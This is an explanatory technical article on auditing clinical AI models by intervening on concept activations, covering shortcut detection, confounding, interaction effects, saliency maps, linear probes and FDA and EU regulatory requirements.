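# Auditing Clinical AI Models by Changing Concept Activations

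## What it means to probe a clinical model through its concepts

Clinical AI models take medical data, such as a chest X-ray, a biopsy slide or a doctor's note, and produce an output relevant to a patient's care, such as the probability of a tumour or the likely presence of a mutation. A developer, hospital or regulator may audit a model to learn how it arrives at its outputs. A concept audit examines the model in terms of findings that a clinician could name. The auditor can record which findings accompany which outputs, or can strengthen or weaken the model's internal representation of one finding and measure how much the output changes.

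In the usual arrangement, a foundation model trained on a very large and broad dataset turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input. A smaller downstream model then turns the embedding into the clinical output. One foundation model can serve many tasks, and each downstream model needs far less training data than a model built from scratch. Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology*, compared 19 pathology foundation models by training downstream models on their embeddings for 31 clinical tasks.

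A pathology slide is too large to process in one pass, so software first cuts it into small square tiles. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns each tile into an embedding of 1,536 numbers. A downstream model then weights the tiles and combines them into one prediction for the slide. Radiology products also use foundation models. In September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a chest X-ray product that DeepHealth built on one. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that the European version handles more than 2.8 million examinations a year. Notes and laboratory values can also be turned into embeddings. *Glyph* (2026) takes embeddings of images, reports and laboratory data and breaks each into clinical concepts.

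The foundation model and the downstream model are not always clearly separate. Campanella and colleagues, in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, adjusted the foundation model while training it to detect EGFR gene mutations in lung cancer, so its embeddings differ from the ones other groups have studied. A large multimodal model, which takes images and text and answers in words, has no separate downstream model, so the auditor chooses an internal layer to serve as the embedding and treats the probability of a word such as "malignant" as the output.

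### Accuracy and reliance

According to *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a clinician or regulator wants to know what a model computes, where it is wrong, and whether its unexpected patterns are real. Test accuracy helps assess the errors, but a model can score well while relying on the wrong thing. A concept audit examines what the model relies on.

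The EGFR model reached a mean AUC of 0.861 on patients from outside institutions. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.) In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) happened to get the same AUC from a rule that ignored the image. They had pooled chest films from two hospital systems, one with pneumonia on 34.2% of films and the other on 1.2%, and the rule ranked each film by its hospital's pneumonia rate. Their result shows that an AUC reveals little about what a model relies on, though it is not evidence against the EGFR model. The concern is greater because Zech and colleagues also trained a network that identified a film's source hospital more than 99.9% of the time for both systems.

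Testing a model at a new hospital can reveal some shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the data without being evidence of the disease, but it can miss others. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that their replicas of published COVID-19 detectors lost half their predictive performance on films from elsewhere. Some of the remaining performance was also suspect, because cues such as the patient's position on the film differed between positive and negative cases in both datasets.

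Recent multimodal models show the same gap. In *MedQA-MM* (2026), which covers six sets of medical questions with images, a panel of open models answered 62.63% correctly with the full input and 53.96% from the text alone. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 80.89 on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with the images and 67.56 without them. Removing the whole image is already a crude intervention. It roughly bounds how much the score depends on the image, but it doesn't show which finding in the image mattered.

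### Concepts, and two ways of examining them

A concept is a property that a clinician can name, such as the presence of lymphocytes, pleural effusion, a tissue fold or ink on the skin. It need not be medical evidence. A tissue fold, for example, is an artefact of slide preparation, but an auditor may care about it more than about tumour cells because a model should not depend on it.

A concept activation is a number that measures how strongly the model's internal representation of one case expresses a concept. A single entry in an embedding usually has no clear meaning, so the auditor needs a tool such as a sparse autoencoder or a concept bottleneck model to translate the embedding into concept activations. These activations describe the model's state, not the patient's. A lymphocyte activation of 4 is not a cell count, and a model can represent a finding that the patient does not have.

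Passive inspection means observing inputs, activations and outputs without changing any of them. Attention maps, which colour the regions a model weighted heavily, are a familiar example. When Neidlinger and colleagues drew these maps for models predicting a genetic feature of colorectal tumours, several of the maps occasionally highlighted pen marks. They concluded that the pen had not skewed classification, because marked slides were spread evenly across the classes. That is reassuring about accuracy in those cohorts, but it doesn't show whether removing the pen marks from a slide would change its score. Qin and colleagues similarly object that most concept methods in pathology only find patterns that correlate with a prediction.

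Active probing means changing a concept activation and measuring the change in the output. *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the "passive" inspection of earlier audits. Its system, PICASSO, turns the embedding of a tissue image into concept activations that an auditor can raise or suppress one at a time.

Observation is still useful, especially for working out what a concept is. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on everyday photographs. A language model received different kinds of evidence about a feature inside a vision model, then predicted which of two new photographs would activate the feature more. On one set of bird pictures, it was right 66.3% of the time when given only strongly activating examples, and 68.2% when also given images showing the effect of turning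 the feature up and down. Replacing those images with weakly activating examples, which require no intervention, raised accuracy to 73.0%. A good set of contrasting examples may therefore help more than an intervention in naming a feature, but finding out how the feature affects a prediction is a separate problem.

### The basic measurement

Let $z$ be the embedding of one case. An encoder rewrites $z$ as a list of concept activations $c = (c_1, c_2, \dots, c_m)$, and a decoder rebuilds an embedding from that list. Write $f(c)$ for the output of the downstream model when it receives the rebuilt embedding. The auditor sets activation $j$ to a chosen value $v$, leaves the other activations as they were, rebuilds the embedding and runs the downstream model again. The effect is the difference in output:

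$$\Delta_j(v) = f(c \text{ with } c_j = v) - f(c)$$

Setting $v$ to zero removes the concept, and setting it above its original value strengthens it.

The comparison is with $f(c)$ and not with the output for the original embedding. Rebuilding an embedding always loses something, and the loss would otherwise pass for an effect of the concept. Gu and colleagues avoid the loss in another way. Their decoder is linear, so each concept has a fixed direction $w_j$ in the model's internal space, and they add only the intended change to the original:

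$$z' = z + (v - c_j)\,w_j$$

If the activation is 2 and the auditor wants to set it to 0, the edit subtracts $2w_j$. The edit doesn't change anything the encoder failed to capture.

The measured effect of changing a concept also depends on whether the output is a logit or a probability. Many classifiers compute a logit, the logarithm of the odds, before converting it to a probability. Adding 3 to a logit always multiplies the odds by about 20, but it can raise a probability from 12% to 73% or only from 95% to 99.8%. Qin and colleagues saw this compression when they strengthened a target concept in one tissue region, generated the altered image and returned it to the classifier. At 40% of full strength, the probability of the target class had already risen from 0.021 to 0.999. At full strength, the concept's activation was nearly three times as high as at 40%, but the probability could barely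 rise further.

### A worked example: the laterality marker

Radiographers mark the left or right side of a chest film with a small letter, and the style of this laterality marker differs between hospitals. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the marker in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* to explain how an observational audit can go wrong. The following example illustrates their point with invented numbers.

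Suppose a pneumonia model computes its logit as −2 + 3 × opacity, where opacity is 1 if the lung shows the whitish patch typical of pneumonia and 0 otherwise. The formula does not use the marker that appears on one hospital's films. But in the films collected for the audit, 80% of films with the marker show opacity, compared with 20% of films without it.

The mean logit is −2 + 3 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the marked films and −2 + 3 × 0.2 = −1.4 for the unmarked films, a gap of 1.8. The average probabilities are 61% and 24%. An auditor with only these figures would have good reason to suspect that the marker affects the model's output, but changing the marker alone does not change the logit of any film.

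An auditor could have avoided the error by comparing marked and unmarked films among those with opacity, where the logits are identical. But the auditor would have had to think of opacity and record whether each film showed it. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, doubt that anyone can list all such confounding factors for natural images.

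The opposite error is worse, because it hides a fault. If the model instead computes −2 + 3 × opacity − 1.8 × marker, the two groups of films have the same mean logit, −1.4, and comparing them shows no effect of the marker. But adding the marker to any film lowers its logit by 1.8, which is enough to make the model miss some pneumonias.

Janizek and colleagues built a test with a similar reversal. They trained an open multimodal model on pictures of simple shapes in which one feature was negatively correlated with the label, then audited it on pictures in which that correlation was positive. An audit by correlation got the direction of the feature's effect right 18% of the time over 60 runs. Their own method computes how the output responds to a very small push along a concept vector (a direction in which the concept is taken to increase), and it got the direction of the effect right 92%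 of the time. They had left out features related to position in the picture, on which the method had already failed, so the 92% covers only more favourable cases.

Working inside the model can still give a wrong answer about which concepts it uses. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network learned to ignore colour, so recolouring a bar did not change its prediction. Yet TCAV, an older method that also measures sensitivity along a concept vector, gave colour a score of 1.0. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) gives a likely reason. When two concepts occur together in the data, their estimated vectors may lie close together, so moving along one also means moving partly along the other.

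The laterality marker probe can fail in this way. If the auditor's "marker" vector also raised opacity by 0.6, the difference between 80% and 20%, the logit would move by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and the active probe would return the same misleading number the observer got. The probe returns zero only if the vector changes the marker alone.

### One case and the average over many

The quantity $\Delta_j(v)$ belongs to a single case. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, keep three quantities apart that are easy to run together: the effect of changing a concept in one case, the average of those effects over many cases, and the plain difference in mean output between cases that have the concept and cases that lack it. For a concept that is either present or absent, Goyal and colleagues define the average effect as

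$$E[f \mid do(C=1)] - E[f \mid do(C=0)]$$

where $do$ means that someone sets the concept and does not merely find it that way. Without the $do$, the expression becomes the observational gap. For the marker the two values are 0 and 1.8.

Abraham and colleagues tested whether explanation methods could recover true effects by having people rewrite restaurant reviews to change one aspect, such as the food or the noise, and keep the rest. Most of the methods failed to beat a simple baseline that used another real review with the desired aspects. These edits changed the text itself, whereas editing an activation measures the same effect only to the extent that the activation represents the concept.

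Even a correct average effect depends on which comparisons the auditor averaged. Suppose half the films in the pneumonia example carry the marker, so that half of all films show opacity. Setting opacity to 1 everywhere adds 3 to the films that lacked it and nothing to the others, for a mean effect of 1.5. Comparing each film with opacity set to 1 against the same film with opacity set to 0 gives a mean effect of 3. Both figures are correct, but either is hard to use if the audit report doesn't say which comparison produced it.

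Opposite effects can also cancel in the average. If raising a concept adds 2 to the logit for half of the patients and subtracts 2 for the other half, the mean effect is zero, the same as for the ignored marker, even though the model depends on the concept in every case. An auditor therefore needs the spread of individual effects, broken down by patient group, as well as the mean.

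## Choosing the question the audit is to answer

An auditor who can measure $\Delta_j(v)$ still has to decide which concept to change, in which patients, and what to compare the result with, and the right choices depend on the question. A hospital worried about marks from its scanner and a developer who wants to know what a mutation model has learned need different experiments, even if they use the same model and software. The table lists six questions that active probing can answer and the minimum model access each requires.

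| Question | What the auditor changes | What the auditor compares | Unit of analysis | Least access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which concepts drive predictions overall? | Removes each concept in turn | Average size of the effect, against removal of random concepts | Patient | Activations; gradients help with a large dictionary |
| Does the model use a suspected shortcut? | Removes the cue where it is present, adds it where it is absent | Effect against a tolerance chosen in advance | Patient | Activations, or outputs alone if the auditor can edit the input |
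| Does it respond properly to a clinical sign? | Raises and lowers the sign in steps | Direction and size against clinical evidence | Patient | Activations |
| Does reliance differ between patient groups? | Makes the same change in every group | Difference between the groups' average effects | Patient, within each group | Activations, plus group labels |
| What would reverse this patient's prediction? | Changes larger and larger sets of concepts | The decision before and after | One case | Activations; gradients guide the search |
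| Do two concepts interact? | Sets neither, each alone, then both | Joint effect against the sum of the separate effects | Patient | Activations |

### From question to experiment

To find which concepts affect predictions most overall, the auditor averages the absolute size of each concept's effect, so that opposite effects don't cancel. PICASSO regularly uses about 10,000 concepts, but at most 30 are active in any one tile, and removing an inactive concept changes nothing. A slide still has thousands of tiles, so Kim and colleagues used gradients to rank the concepts and removed them in that order. They compared this with removal in random order, since removing enough concepts in any order will eventually change a prediction.

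For a suspected shortcut, the correct effect is zero, but no experiment will measure exactly zero, so the auditor needs to choose a tolerance before seeing the results. Suppose a hospital will accept a shift of up to 0.2 in the logit from ink on the skin. A mean effect of 0.05 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.20 supports the claim that the effect of ink is within this tolerance. With the same mean and an interval from −1.5 to 1.6, the effect could be well outside it, but a careless report would describe both results as "no significant effect".

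For a recognised clinical sign, an audit can often test more than whether the model's output moves in the right direction, because clinical evidence often allows a rough prediction of how far it should move. Suppose 80% of patients with the disease have the sign and 10% of patients without it do. The sign's presence multiplies the odds of disease by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and its absence multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Changing the sign from absent to present should therefore multiply the odds by 36, which adds about 3.6 to the logit. If the logit rises by only 0.3, the model barely uses the sign, and if it rises by 9, the sign overrides nearly everything else. The logit of a good model may well rise by less than 3.6, because other findings in the same image usually carry some of the same information.

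When comparing patient groups, such as skin types in dermatology, the auditor should use logits rather than probabilities. The same change in logit changes the probability less near 0% or 100%, so two groups with different baseline risks can appear to differ even if the model treats them identically. The auditor should also distinguish how much the model relies on a concept in each group from how often the concept occurs there. With two groups of equal size, it takes about four times as many patients to estimate the difference between their effects as precisely as the overall effect.

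The search for a smallest set of changes concerns one patient, so it can't show what the model relies on in general. *Beyond Explanation* (Thapa, Quest and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that tries only the concepts at the top of a gradient ranking, so "smallest" there means smallest among those concepts.

Interaction takes four runs per case. Write $f(a,b)$ for the logit with one concept at level $a$ and another at level $b$, where 0 means absent and 1 means present. The interaction is

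$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

and it is zero if the two effects simply add. Thirty active concepts already make 435 pairs, so the auditor usually has to pick the pairs in advance.

All six questions are about what the model uses, which is a separate matter from whether it represents a finding at all. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 short patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose language model, and it detected 65 of the 144 hazardous ones. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal states distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. Part of that score may come from recognizing the source of each case, because a physician had written half of them, and 132 of those 200 were hazardous, compared with 12 of the 200 real patient messages. A rule that only told the two sources apart would reach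 an AUC of 0.83. But even a flawless classifier would show only that the information is present somewhere in the model, which still missed more than half of the hazards. The team also edited the concepts most associated with each type of hazard in a second language model, which had built-in medical concepts. The results were statistically indistinguishable from those of editing random concepts.

The unit of analysis matters most in pathology, where one patient can supply thousands of tiles. Suppose an auditor measures an effect on 50 tiles from each of 100 patients, and effects within a patient have a correlation of 0.3. The 5,000 tiles then carry about as much information as 5,000/(1 + 49 × 0.3) ≈ 318 independent ones, and a confidence interval calculated as if all 5,000 were independent will be about four times too narrow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns against the same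 error in its draft guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), and suggests methods that allow for repeated measurements, such as bootstrap resampling. An auditor would resample whole patients, with all their tiles, to see how much the average effect varies.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A concept is necessary for a prediction if removing it makes the prediction fall, and sufficient if adding it makes the prediction rise. The two tests can disagree, so running only one is not enough to establish both necessity and sufficiency.

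Suppose a tumour model detects enlarged nuclei ($a$) and crowded sheets of cells ($b$), each absent (0) or present (1), and computes its logit as −3 + 6 × max($a$, $b$). Either finding alone is enough to raise the logit from −3 to 3.

| Enlarged nuclei | Crowded sheets | Logit | Tumour probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 5% |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 95% |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 95% |

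In a patient with both findings, removing the enlarged nuclei leaves the probability at 95%, and so does removing the crowded sheets. An auditor who removes one concept at a time would wrongly conclude that the model ignores both, though they are the only concepts it uses. Adding either finding to a patient who has neither raises the probability from 5% to 95%. This redundancy appears in the interaction formula as a negative value, $I$ = 3 − 3 − 3 + (−3) = −6.

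The tests can also disagree the other way. If the probability is high only when both findings are present, as with a logit of −3 + 6$ab$ ($I$ = +6), then removing either finding from a patient with both lowers the probability from 95% to 5%, while adding just one to a patient with neither leaves it unchanged.

Redundancy is likely because a sparse autoencoder can spread one finding over several features. Kim and colleagues found five features that represent tissue folds. An auditor who removes one of them and sees no change has learned little about the effect of folds, since the other four may carry the same information. The sensible test removes all five together, and then each alone if the auditor needs to know their separate effects. The same caution applies to the team's tumour model, where removing the top five concepts reversed more than 80% of tumour calls. Any one of those concepts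 might be dispensable, even though the five as a group are necessary for most of the calls.

Whether a concept is sufficient also depends on the rest of the case. Adding 6 to a logit of −3 produces a confident tumour call, but adding 6 to a logit of −9 doesn't. An auditor who calls a concept "sufficient" should therefore say what kind of patient they tested it in.

### Questions about the model and questions about patients

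Suppose an auditor raises a "lymphocyte" activation and a survival model predicts a longer life. This is a finding about the survival model. It is tempting to read it as a finding about treatment, especially when the edit imitates one, as in the simulated lymphocyte therapy that Kim and colleagues ran on breast cancer slides. They are clear that their simulation cannot replace prospective trials. The two claims concern different quantities:

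$$E[f \mid do(\text{activation high})] - E[f \mid do(\text{activation low})]$$

$$E[Y \mid do(\text{treatment})] - E[Y \mid do(\text{no treatment})]$$

where $f$ is the model's prediction and $Y$ is how long the patient actually lives.

A model's reliance on a concept can differ greatly from the concept's effect on patients. In an invented example, half of the patients have a mild tumour type, with 90% alive after five years, and half have an aggressive type, with 50% alive. Lymphocytes are dense in 80% of the mild tumours and 20% of the aggressive ones, but have no effect of their own on survival. Five-year survival is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% among patients with dense lymphocytes and 58% among the rest. A model given only lymphocyte density that predicts 82% and 58% is perfectly calibrated. Raising the lymphocyte concept adds 24 percentage points to the predicted survival, so the auditor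 rightly reports that the model relies on lymphocytes, but a treatment that added lymphocytes to the tumour would not change any patient's survival.

Active probing removes the confounding between a concept and the model's output, which was the problem with the laterality marker. It does nothing about the confounding in the data from which the model learned. To turn the result into a claim about treatment, the auditor would have to assume all of the following:

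1. The edit matches what the treatment does to tissue: the same kind of cell, in the same places and in similar numbers.
2. The treatment has no important effect on survival by another route. Lymphocyte therapy comes with drugs that have serious toxicity of their own, and a slide from before treatment can't show it.
3. The survival model has learned the causal effect of lymphocytes, with nothing like tumour type behind the association.
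4. Lymphocytes that arrive after treatment affect survival as much as those that were already there at diagnosis, including at densities that few patients in the training data had.

Further probing of the survival model can't establish any of these. They need evidence about treated patients, ideally from a randomised trial.

The word "causal" can be confusing here. Thapa and colleagues separate causal from spurious concepts by finding which changes flip the model's prediction, so a scanner mark could be causal in this sense.

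Some questions about patients need no causal claim. Kim and colleagues report that two concepts for "hobnailing", in which tumour cells bulge into the space inside a gland, correlate with EGFR mutation in 530 lung cancer patients, with coefficients of 0.19 and 0.33. They compared the concepts with the patients' mutation results and did not change any activations. The stronger correlation accounts for about 11% of the variation in mutation status, and they want independent cohorts to confirm the finding before anyone uses it in care.

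### Access to the model

An auditor who can see only the model's outputs can submit images or notes and read the answers. The auditor can also edit the inputs, for example by erasing the laterality marker from a film, but can't change activations. Editing the inputs may be enough to settle a question about a visible shortcut.

The auditor must be able to extract an embedding, alter it and run the downstream model on the altered version. If the vendor only exports embeddings, the auditor can inspect them but can't test how changing them affects the model's output. The auditor also needs a concept dictionary that fits the foundation model. Kim and colleagues trained theirs in only about 14 hours on a single graphics processor, but they used embeddings of more than 120 million tiles. A published dictionary may fit poorly if the vendor has adjusted the foundation model, as Campanella and colleagues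 did for their EGFR detector.

Gradients measure how fast the output changes as each activation changes, and one calculation gives them for every concept. An auditor without gradients can change the activations slightly, one at a time, which makes the audit slower but rules out few questions. None of the six questions requires the weights, the learned numbers inside the model, though an auditor who has them can compute everything else. If the downstream model is linear, with logit $\beta \cdot z + b$, then raising activation $j$ by $d$ adds $d\,(\beta \cdot w_j)$ to the logit in every case, and the auditor can calculate the effect without running the model on any patients.

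Published audits tend to use models that anyone can download, and Basu and colleagues chose Qwen for that reason. Commercial products are harder to access. In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), many such devices are built on another company's foundation model and offer little insight into its training data or architecture. Even the device maker may therefore be unable to change the model's activations.

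### What regulators ask for

Neither the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance nor the EU AI Act calls for concept interventions. The draft is not binding. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing it is one of the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

In the draft, the FDA asks companies to analyse performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinical site and equipment, among other factors, and to test robustness to foreseeable changes in the input. It also warns of "spurious learnings", the problem that concept audits address, and gives the example of a model that uses demographic information because one group was more often ill in the training data. It proposes diverse test data and subgroup analysis as remedies, but these examine outputs, so a shortcut that works equally well at every test site would pass.

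The FDA also wants a description of the model detailed enough for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent one. But a rebuilt model could pick up different shortcuts from the original, so auditors would still need the original. The agency cautions that poorly designed explanation tools can seriously mislead users, and it asks companies to validate these tools by testing. A company that displayed concept activations to clinicians would have to show that the activations mean what their labels suggest, and interventions are one way to do that.

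In the European Union, an AI medical device that needs approval from an outside body generally counts as high-risk under the AI Act. Its developer will have duties covering risk management, data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

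The requirements device makers will have to meet by then are still uncertain. Under the amended text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Commission can limit particular duties where product law already gives equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) explains that the Commission also proposed in December 2025 to exempt medical devices from the high-risk requirements altogether. The July 2026 amendment did not include that exemption, and Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess devices, confirms that the requirements still apply directly to medical devices.

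The Act's rule on human oversight may be its closest provision to a concept audit. Basu and colleagues cite the requirement that users be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". A developer could offer concept intervention results as partial evidence of meeting this requirement, but the Act does not specify a method, and ordinary performance tests might satisfy an assessor equally well.

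## Finding candidate concepts by observation

An auditor has to identify a concept before intervening on it. Ink on the skin is a known concern, but a model may also depend on something nobody suspects. A dictionary of thousands of concepts is too large to test carefully one by one, so auditors use passive tools to draw up a shortlist.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours an image according to how much each part contributed to the output. Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods, suits convolutional networks, whose late layers hold a stack of coarse grids that record where various patterns appear in the image. Write $A_k(x,y)$ for the value of grid $k$ at one position. Grad-CAM uses gradients to find a weight $w_k$ for each grid and adds the grids together:

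$$M(x,y) = \sum_k w_k A_k(x,y)$$

It then displays the positive part of $M$. In a network that averages each grid and applies a linear layer, the average of $M$ over all positions equals the logit, up to a constant and a scale factor. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that such a map only rearranges the score, so it isn't independent evidence about the decision.

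Researchers have used saliency maps to find real shortcuts, including laterality markers, but the maps show only where in an image the model responds. If a map highlights a mole, the model could be using its colour, its border or the ink around it. A property such as the overall brightness of the image has no location to highlight. *RoentMod* (2025) adds that experts have to review large sets of maps by hand and, more seriously, that some maps barely change when researchers randomise the model's weights.

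The maps that Chapagai and colleagues studied did change under that test but were still poor guides. The team trained two chest X-ray classifiers on films from one US hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. On the Stanford films, the peak of the better model's map fell inside the finding 57.5% of the time, against 88.8% for radiologists marking the same findings. The team then counted a map as plausible if it was concentrated on the chest, and tested whether plausible maps went with correct predictions. For the convolutional network, concentration on the chest separated correct from false positive calls with an AUC of 0.484 at the training hospital, which is no better than chance, and 0.618 in Hanoi. The distance between the logit and the decision threshold separated them better in both places (0.646 and 0.685). Adding the map to a confidence-based error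 detector tuned at the training hospital made the detector slightly worse in Hanoi.

That study was about errors, and a model can reach a correct answer through a shortcut, so maps may still suggest concepts worth testing. But an auditor shouldn't rule out a shortcut just because a map highlights the right area.

People would not recognise some shortcuts even on a perfect map. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) looks for these by comparing maps across tasks. In earlier work, the same group compared maps from Alzheimer's classifiers with maps from models predicting sex or race, and concluded that the disease classifiers exploited both. Similar maps make sex or race a reasonable candidate, though two models can respond to the same region for different reasons.

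### The images that activate a feature most

A feature in a sparse autoencoder has no name, so auditors usually look at the images that activate it most strongly. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses an AI model for this step. The model receives the five training radiographs that most strongly activate a feature, with the activation overlaid. It then rates the feature from 0 (clear evidence of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung) to 10 (a clearly spurious cue, such as a chest drain).

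Five images can mislead an auditor about which concept a feature represents. For example, doctors insert chest drains to treat pneumothorax, so all five images may show both the drain and the collapsed lung. To tell which one activates the feature, the auditor needs images with a drain but no remaining pneumothorax, and images with an untreated pneumothorax. The downstream model may still give the feature no weight.

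Automatic naming is faster but less reliable. *MEDCONCEPT* (Haque, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) gave each feature of a CT model the medical term whose text embedding lay closest to the feature's direction. A separate language model then checked the 25 most active terms for each scan against the radiologist's report. In one dataset, the report supported a median of roughly a third of the terms. In another, it supported fewer than a tenth, and the checker rated more than 80% as contradicted or unsupported. Radiologists leave out much of what a scan shows, so some rejected terms may be right, but figures this low are a good reason to look at the images before trusting a name.

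### Correlation with outputs

If every image has a score for every concept, an auditor can look for concepts that accompany particular outputs or errors. Vision-language models made this practical, because they place images and text in a shared space and can score how well any phrase matches any image. In *Transparent medical image AI via an image–text foundation model grounded in medical literature*, Kim, Gadgil and colleagues (2024) trained a vision-language model called MONET on dermatology images and used it to audit skin cancer classifiers.

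MA-MONET groups similar test images and finds the groups on which the classifier does badly. It then lists the concepts that distinguish each of these from a similar group on which the classifier does well. When a classifier trained on images from Vienna lost accuracy in Barcelona, the method linked several high-error groups to redness. Red lesions were more often benign in the Vienna images and malignant in the Barcelona ones, so redness could plausibly have misled the classifier. But the method found only an association, and the actual cause could be something else that occurs with redness.

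Larger vocabularies make strange associations easier to find. In *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to predict 221 diagnoses from CT scans, then compared each classifier's direction with those of 376,194 phrases from radiology reports. One phrase about calcified arteries ranked first for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depressive disorder. Arteries calcify with age, so the classifiers may be using age or general ill health. The team calls such phrases "candidate proxy directions" because the ranking only compares directions and doesn't check whether a given patient's scan shows the finding. They want patient-level evidence and an intervention before anyone calls one a shortcut.

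A reviewer had raised this point about CLEAR, a chest X-ray model with the same corresponding author, objecting in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* that its concept scores reflect statistical similarity and don't trace a prediction to its cause. The developers replied that three radiologists had judged 89.8% of the top-ranked concepts relevant to the disease in question and none to be artefacts. This shows that the concepts make medical sense, but not that the model uses them. The developers also removed concepts related to atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, from the task of detecting an enlarged mediastinum, and the AUC rose from 0.727 to 0.784. This answers the objection better because removing the concepts changed the model's predictions.

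### Tests that condition on other concepts

An auditor can reduce confounding without an intervention by testing whether a concept adds information about the model's output beyond what the other concepts on the list provide. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *Testing Semantic Importance via Betting*, give the example of a model that recognises dogs. The concept "stick" may be associated with the output because dogs often carry sticks, but add no information once "tail" and "paws" are known.

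Write $\hat Y$ for the model's output, $Z_j$ for the score of concept $j$ and $Z_{-j}$ for the scores of all the others. The ordinary test and the conditional test start from different null hypotheses:

$$\hat Y \perp Z_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat Y \perp Z_j \mid Z_{-j}$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". For the conditional test, the auditor replaces each image's "stick" score with one drawn from images whose other scores are similar. If "stick" adds nothing, the real scores should fit the outputs no better than the replacements.

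The test is a series of bets that the real scores fit better, starting with 1 unit of money. If the concept adds nothing, the bets are fair, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The auditor declares the concept important when the total reaches 20, which keeps the false positive rate to at most 5%. Concepts that reach 20 sooner rank higher. Another version of the test applies to a single image.

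In the laterality marker example, a conditional test would rule out the marker as long as opacity was on the list. The test can also rule out concepts the model uses. If the list contains both "ink" and "pen mark", each adds little once the other is known, and the test may find neither important even if the model relies heavily on ink. A positive result doesn't prove that the model uses the concept, either. Teneggi and Sulam show that the output of a linear classifier can depend statistically on a concept even when moving along the concept's vector leaves the output unchanged. This can happen because the concept and the output are both computed from the same embedding, and other parts of that embedding can link them.

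### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that an auditor trains to predict a property, such as the patient's sex, from a model's embedding. A model may not use information that a probe can detect, as Qwen's missed hazards suggested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

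*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains how this can happen even when two tasks use exactly the same features. Suppose an embedding has two entries, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The disease model computes its logit as $z_1 + z_2$, and a probe for sex computes $z_1 - z_2$. Raising $z_1$ by 1 and lowering $z_2$ by 1 changes the probe's output by 2 but leaves the disease logit unchanged. The probe could therefore be perfectly accurate even if the disease model made no use of sex.

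Something similar happens in real chest X-ray models. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six foundation models on 230,697 films. They subtracted from each embedding the part that a linear regression could predict from a patient characteristic, retrained the downstream classifier, and measured how much its AUC fell.

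| Characteristic | AUC of the probe | Average fall in AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to read from the embeddings, but removing it made almost no difference. Removing heart failure, which was harder to read, made the most difference. A small effect doesn't show that a model ignores a characteristic, for two reasons. First, the team removed only the linear part, so a more flexible classifier could still recover sex from the altered embeddings with an AUC of 0.97, although a nonlinear removal method gave the same ranking for the five characteristics they tried. Second, they retrained the classifier, so it could make up for the loss with other information. The experiment therefore measures how much a classifier needs a characteristic, which may be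 less than how much an existing downstream model uses it.

The same study suggests a way to choose candidates with less work. How strongly a characteristic was associated with a finding in the hospital's own records explained about half of the variation in these effects, so an auditor with a long list could start with the characteristics most strongly associated with the diagnosis in those records.

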